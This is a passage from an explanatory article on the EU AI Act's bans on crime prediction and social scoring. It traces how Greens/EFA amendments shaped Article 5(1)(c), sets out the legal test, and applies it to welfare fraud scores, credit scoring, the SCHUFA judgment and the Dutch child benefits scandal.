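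Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The group welcomed the outcome, but these totals do not show how its members voted or whether its Pirate members voted with the Greens.

### The ban in 2026

The clause's meaning still depends largely on the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum had found no announced enforcement action by early 2026 and described supervision of the bans as highly fragmented and decentralised. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, national authorities could therefore disagree about, for example, whether using a criminal record exempts a score from the ban.

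In its guidelines, the European Commission also mentions the best-known European tools but does not say whether the ban covers any of them. It gives the Dutch Crime Anticipation System and the German PRECOBS program as examples of crime forecasting, and mentions OxRec, which the Dutch probation service has used to predict violent reoffending. PRECOBS appears to fall outside the ban. The Crime Anticipation System probably does too, because it scores map squares rather than the suspects whose homes it takes into account.

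In June 2026, Parliament approved amendments to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It presented three main changes: later deadlines for some obligations, simpler rules for machinery, and a new ban on using AI to create child sexual abuse material and on "nudifier" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. None of the three altered the bans on crime prediction and social scoring. The abstentions suggest that many members had doubts about the package, but the totals do not show which groups those members belonged to.

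Greens/EFA then campaigned for enforcement of the new ban, calling in *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* for every EU country to have authorities ready to act from 2 December 2026, when the ban took effect. The call came from two of the group's members, Terry Reintke and Lena Schilling, and 119 members from five political groups signed it. Its demands concern only sexual deepfakes, but any ban in Article 5, including the one on predictive policing, achieves little if national authorities do not enforce it.

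Another proposal could increase the data available for prediction. On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for Europol. The agency may currently store personal data in its operational system only if the data fall into defined categories, such as suspects and victims, and relate to an existing investigation. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) warned that Europol could collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether the data were relevant. The proposal would also let Europol take part in EU-funded research on new policing technology. The Commission argues that the agency has to keep pace with technological change and that less manual handling of data would free national police for their core work.

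The criticism comes from Statewatch, not Greens/EFA. Collecting more data would not by itself make a banned score lawful, because a record about someone with no known connection to a crime does not supply the facts that the exception in Article 5(1)(d) requires. But police with more records of a person's contacts and movements would find it easier to argue that a score was based on more than a profile.

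## The ban on social scoring

Parliament and the governments argued relatively little about social scoring. The legal scholar Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, counts only one major change to the Commission's clause, the extension of the ban from public authorities to private companies. Lagodinsky proposed deleting the conditions that limit the ban to certain kinds of unfair treatment. His proposal failed, and those conditions now largely determine which scores are lawful.

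### Four versions of the clause

The clause the Commission proposed in 2021 would have banned public authorities, and anyone acting for them, from using AI to rate people's "trustworthiness" over time. It would have applied only if the score led to unfavourable treatment that was either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

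In June 2022 Lagodinsky tabled amendments to recital 17 and Article 5, which Parltrack lists. Amendment 435 removed the limit to public authorities from the recital and added "social standing" to trustworthiness. Amendment 1195 made similar changes to the article. Parltrack's merged wording leaves it unclear whether he also deleted "by public authorities" there, but the article would have contradicted the recital if he had not. Amendments 1203 and 1214 deleted the two conditions, so that a score "potentially leading" to any unfavourable treatment would have been enough for the ban to apply.

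Read literally, this would have stopped a bank from using AI to judge whether a borrower can be trusted to repay, since refusing a loan is unfavourable treatment. Lagodinsky may not have meant to go so far, because in March 2022 he had proposed classifying risk assessments for access to services, including those that set insurance premiums, as high-risk. That implies they would remain lawful.

The European Parliament (2024) published its mandate side by side with the Commission's text. The table compares both with Lagodinsky's version and the final Article 5(1)(c).

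| | Commission, 2021 | Lagodinsky, June 2022 | Mandate, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Public authorities and those acting for them | Everyone, according to the recital | Everyone | Everyone |
| What the score rates | Trustworthiness | Trustworthiness or social standing | Not limited | Not limited |
| Whom it rates | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals and groups | Individuals and groups |
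| Personal characteristics used | Known or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted |
| Treatment required | In an unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate | Any unfavourable treatment, even if only potential | As in the Commission's text | As in the Commission's text |
| Exception in the recital | None | None | None | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |

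Amendment 218 of the mandate extended the ban to everyone and dropped "trustworthiness", which also excluded "social standing". Amendment 40 made the matching change to the recital. Parliament also wanted to define social scoring, with socio-economic status as one possible basis for a score. It wanted to define social behaviour as the way a person interacts with and influences others. Neither definition is in the final Act.

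The final version of the recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 31*, refers to scoring by "public or private actors". A new last sentence adds that the ban should not affect lawful evaluation of people for a specific purpose. This reassures banks and insurers, but it is somewhat circular, because an evaluation that Article 5 bans is not lawful.

### Which demands survived

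The final text includes three changes to the Commission's proposal that Lagodinsky had asked for: the extension of the ban to private companies, the word "inferred", and the recital's reference to scores built from "multiple data points". Other members may have asked for the same wording.

The group was certainly not the first to propose extending the ban to private companies. According to Genicot, the EU's data protection authorities had suggested it in their opinion on the proposal, published a year before Lagodinsky's amendment. The Council also adopted it in its position of late 2022. By June 2023 both Parliament and the Council supported the extension, so the ban would very likely have covered private companies even without Greens/EFA.

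Lagodinsky's Amendment 438 had less success. It proposed a recital calling for a ban on intrusive monitoring that flags rule-breaking or fraud where one side has power over the other. Its examples were software that universities use to watch students during exams and software that employers use to watch staff. Amendment 1306 would have made the matching change to Article 5, a ban on constant monitoring, but Parliament left it out of its mandate. An earlier version of the proposal, tabled in the culture committee in April 2022, gave only education as an example, and Lagodinsky widened it to include workplaces. An employer who uses AI to score staff from constant monitoring now breaches the scoring ban only if the resulting treatment meets one of the ban's two conditions.

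### The legal test

A score falls under the final ban if it meets all of these requirements:

1. An AI system produces it. The ban binds both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, using their social behaviour or their personal or personality characteristics.
3. The score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of a person or group.
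4. That treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's social behaviour or its gravity.

The second requirement excludes little. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the Commission's non-binding guidelines count paying debts and using services as social behaviour, and income, profession and ethnicity as personal characteristics. Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that would not qualify. The reference to time excludes a one-off rating from a single context. A system that uses weeks of camera and motion-sensor data from a refugee camp to judge who may abscond can still qualify.

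Under the guidelines, the third requirement is met if the score played a sufficiently important part in the treatment. The ban can apply even if a human makes the final decision, and it does not contain the word "solely", which weakens the ban on crime prediction. It can also apply before any harm occurs, provided that the system is capable of causing harm or intended to do so. The guidelines therefore partly restore Lagodinsky's "potentially", but only for treatment that also meets the fourth requirement.

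### A welfare agency's fraud score

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to give every claimant a fraud score, and inspectors visit the people with the highest scores. If the system looks for mismatches between the income people declare and the wages their employers report, the agency is probably not violating the ban. The data concern entitlement to the benefit, and a visit to clear up a mismatch is proportionate.

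The ban applies if the system also uses a claimant's social media activity, performance at work or spouse's nationality. The guidelines give an almost identical example of a banned practice. They also include a tax authority that selects people for inspection partly because of their social habits and internet connections, so in the Commission's view an inspection can itself be unfavourable treatment.

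Low income is harder to classify. An agency has to know what claimants earn, so the data comes from a related context. But if poverty itself raises the score, the poorest claimants face the most inspections even if they have done nothing to prompt them. The guidelines treat a fraud score for child benefit recipients as banned when criteria such as low income or nationality could lead to unjust treatment and severe hardship. They leave open whether low income alone would be enough for a ban if the only consequence were an extra letter asking for payslips.

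### A bank's credit score

A bank's score for loan applicants meets the first three requirements if AI produces it and a low score leads to a refusal. The main authority on the second and third is a December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, although it concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had sold a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave her the figure, 85.96%, and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as a business secret.

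The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA lent no money, so it could argue that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

In its guidelines, the Commission uses the judgment to show that a credit score evaluates personal characteristics. It also accepts that one organisation can produce a score that leads another to treat someone unfavourably. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the ban just because a bank makes the final decision.

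Most credit scores should still pass the fourth requirement, because past loans and unpaid bills are relevant to a new loan. The guidelines treat scoring based on relevant financial data as lawful if it complies with consumer and financial law, and such systems are normally high-risk. The ban would cover a housing loan score based on unrelated personal characteristics. It would also cover a life insurer that uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set its terms, an example that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* also cites.

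Lenders that use details such as the hour at which someone applies online fall between these cases. Even if such details predict repayment, that does not show that refusing the loan is fair, and the clause requires the treatment to be justified. Landlords and employers in some countries also consult credit scores, and Genicot argues that the ban could apply to this in the EU even if the score was lawful when a bank used it.

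### The Dutch child benefits scandal

In the scandal that Van Sparrentak cited, the Dutch tax authority falsely accused parents of fraud from about 2005 to 2019, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. It could demand a whole year's childcare benefit back, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. An early estimate was about 26,000 parents, and the authorities later recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after promising each affected family €30,000 in compensation.

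The authority began using its risk-scoring model in 2013. The model was self-learning, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The final ban would probably have covered the Dutch tax authority's childcare benefit model. The model used a personal characteristic that does not show whether someone is entitled to the benefit, and its scores exposed people to investigations with ruinous consequences. The guidelines refer to the Dutch case when they describe banned scoring of child benefit recipients. The tax authority's best defence would have been that the model only chose which files to check, while officials and a harsh repayment rule caused the harm. That defence looks weak under the guidelines, because the score need not be the only cause of the harm.

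However, it points to a limit of the ban. Officials also investigated parents without using the model, and the repayment rule applied no matter how a file had reached them. Without the model, fewer foreign parents might have come under suspicion, but many families would still have lost their money.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraud, called FSV, with about 270,000 people on it. The Dutch data protection authority found that the list had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. Such a list is not necessarily an AI system, so Article 5 might not have applied, but data protection law already did. Van Sparrentak's promise in the Greens/EFA release, that people would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", is therefore too optimistic if it rests on this ban alone. The Act's other safeguards would matter at least as much as the ban.

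### Too narrow or too broad?

Campaigners feared in 2023 that the ban would miss welfare scoring. Human Rights Watch's *Proposed amendments to the proposal for an EU AI Act* (2023), written with EDRi and the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, objected that the drafts would class most such systems as high-risk rather than ban them. The paper's main example was the French family benefits fund, CAF, which scores recipients using hundreds of data points and investigates those who seem risky. It also cited SyRI, a defunct Dutch system that combined records on work, housing, benefits and debt to flag people for fraud investigations, and an Austrian algorithm that influences who gets help finding a job. The three groups wanted the clause to name public benefits, housing, employment, education and health.

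The final text has no such list, but the guidelines partly answer the complaint by treating several kinds of welfare scoring as banned. A system like CAF's is still a difficult case. The fund can argue that it needs most of its data to calculate benefits, so the data comes from a related context. Claimants would then have to show that the treatment is unjustified, which Lagodinsky's version would not have required. His proposed ban on constant monitoring for fraud might also have helped them, since a benefits fund has power over people who depend on it.

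The organisations went further and called for a ban on AI social scoring in all circumstances, arguing that a good result for one person means a worse one for another. This argument is weak because any way of distributing something scarce, such as social housing, leaves some people worse off than others, whether a computer or an official draws up the list.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had the opposite worry. Grady's *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector* criticised the Council's plan to include companies and argued that consumers benefit from scores. Gig workers use ratings to attract customers, and game companies use reputation systems to reward good behaviour. The streaming platform Twitch bans users for some offences committed offline, and Match Group, which owns Tinder, can exclude someone from all its dating services for conduct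 unrelated to dating. Grady thought existing law, especially the EU's Digital Services Act, already dealt with the risks.

Most of these practices appear to be allowed under the final clause. The guidelines exclude ordinary customer ratings from the ban unless an AI system combines them with other data in a way that meets the ban's test, and they allow platforms to assess users for safety if the data is relevant and the consequences are proportionate. Grady has a better argument about Twitch and Match Group, because they deliberately use information from one part of a person's life in another. But a company can ban a user after a confirmed assault without using an AI score. If it did use one, it could argue that violence elsewhere is relevant to the safety of its other users. Grady's objection would have been stronger against Lagodinsky's version, which had no test of relevance or proportionality.

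### An imagined China or a European tool?

Scholars disagree about whether the clause addresses a real European problem. Sceptics believe lawmakers wrote it in response to a Chinese system that does not exist. China has never given all its citizens a single national score. Its social credit system mostly tracks whether companies comply with regulations, and the local schemes that score residents have been limited experiments, many of them voluntary. The harshest measure against individuals is a court blacklist, which doesn't score people but can bar those who evade judgments from flights and high-speed trains.

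There is good evidence that lawmakers had China in mind. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, justified the ban in 2023 by saying that China used social scoring "to control individuals". The sceptics conclude that courts should read the clause narrowly. They point out that almost all scoring uses social behaviour in some sense, and that whether two contexts are related is a matter of degree. They would rather regulate data quality and give people a way to challenge their scores, and they warn that the human judgment a score replaces may be worse than the score.

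Genicot accepts that the common picture of China is exaggerated but thinks the ban's wording is flexible enough to protect Europeans from disproportionate uses of ordinary scores. Europe had such scores long before China's caused concern. In 1970 the French health ministry designed GAMIN, which used medical certificates and details such as the parents' occupation to identify children at risk. Children from poorer families were more likely to be labelled at risk, and criticism of the system helped to produce France's 1978 limits on automated decisions, a forerunner of the GDPR rule at issue in the SCHUFA case.

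The text supports Genicot's view. Nothing in it limits the ban to a state-run score for every citizen, and the mention of private companies would make little sense if it did. Most of the guidelines' examples are also recognisably European. But the guidelines are not fully independent support, because he sent a draft of his article to the Commission team writing them, and they repeat some of his statements. The sceptics are right that the clause gives companies little certainty, because a lender can know exactly which data it uses and still not know whether a court will consider them unrelated.

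### Enforcement and the group's silence

Greens/EFA does not appear to have criticised the final clause publicly. Its press release on the March 2024 vote does not mention social scoring. In that release, Lagodinsky lists a ban on some "categorization of citizens" among the successes, but this probably refers to the separate ban on sorting people by biometric data. Human Rights Watch and its partners made the complaint about welfare scoring, although Lagodinsky had proposed amendments that would have addressed much of it.

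The Future of Privacy Forum found that nobody had announced any enforcement of the scoring ban by early 2026. The GDPR is the better-tested route for someone challenging an unfair score. It applies whether or not the software counts as AI, and it has already led to the SCHUFA judgment and the ruling against the Dutch blacklist. But unlike the scoring ban, its rule on automated decisions has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. A claimant whose national law authorises a fully automated fraud score may therefore have the most to gain from a first case under Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act.
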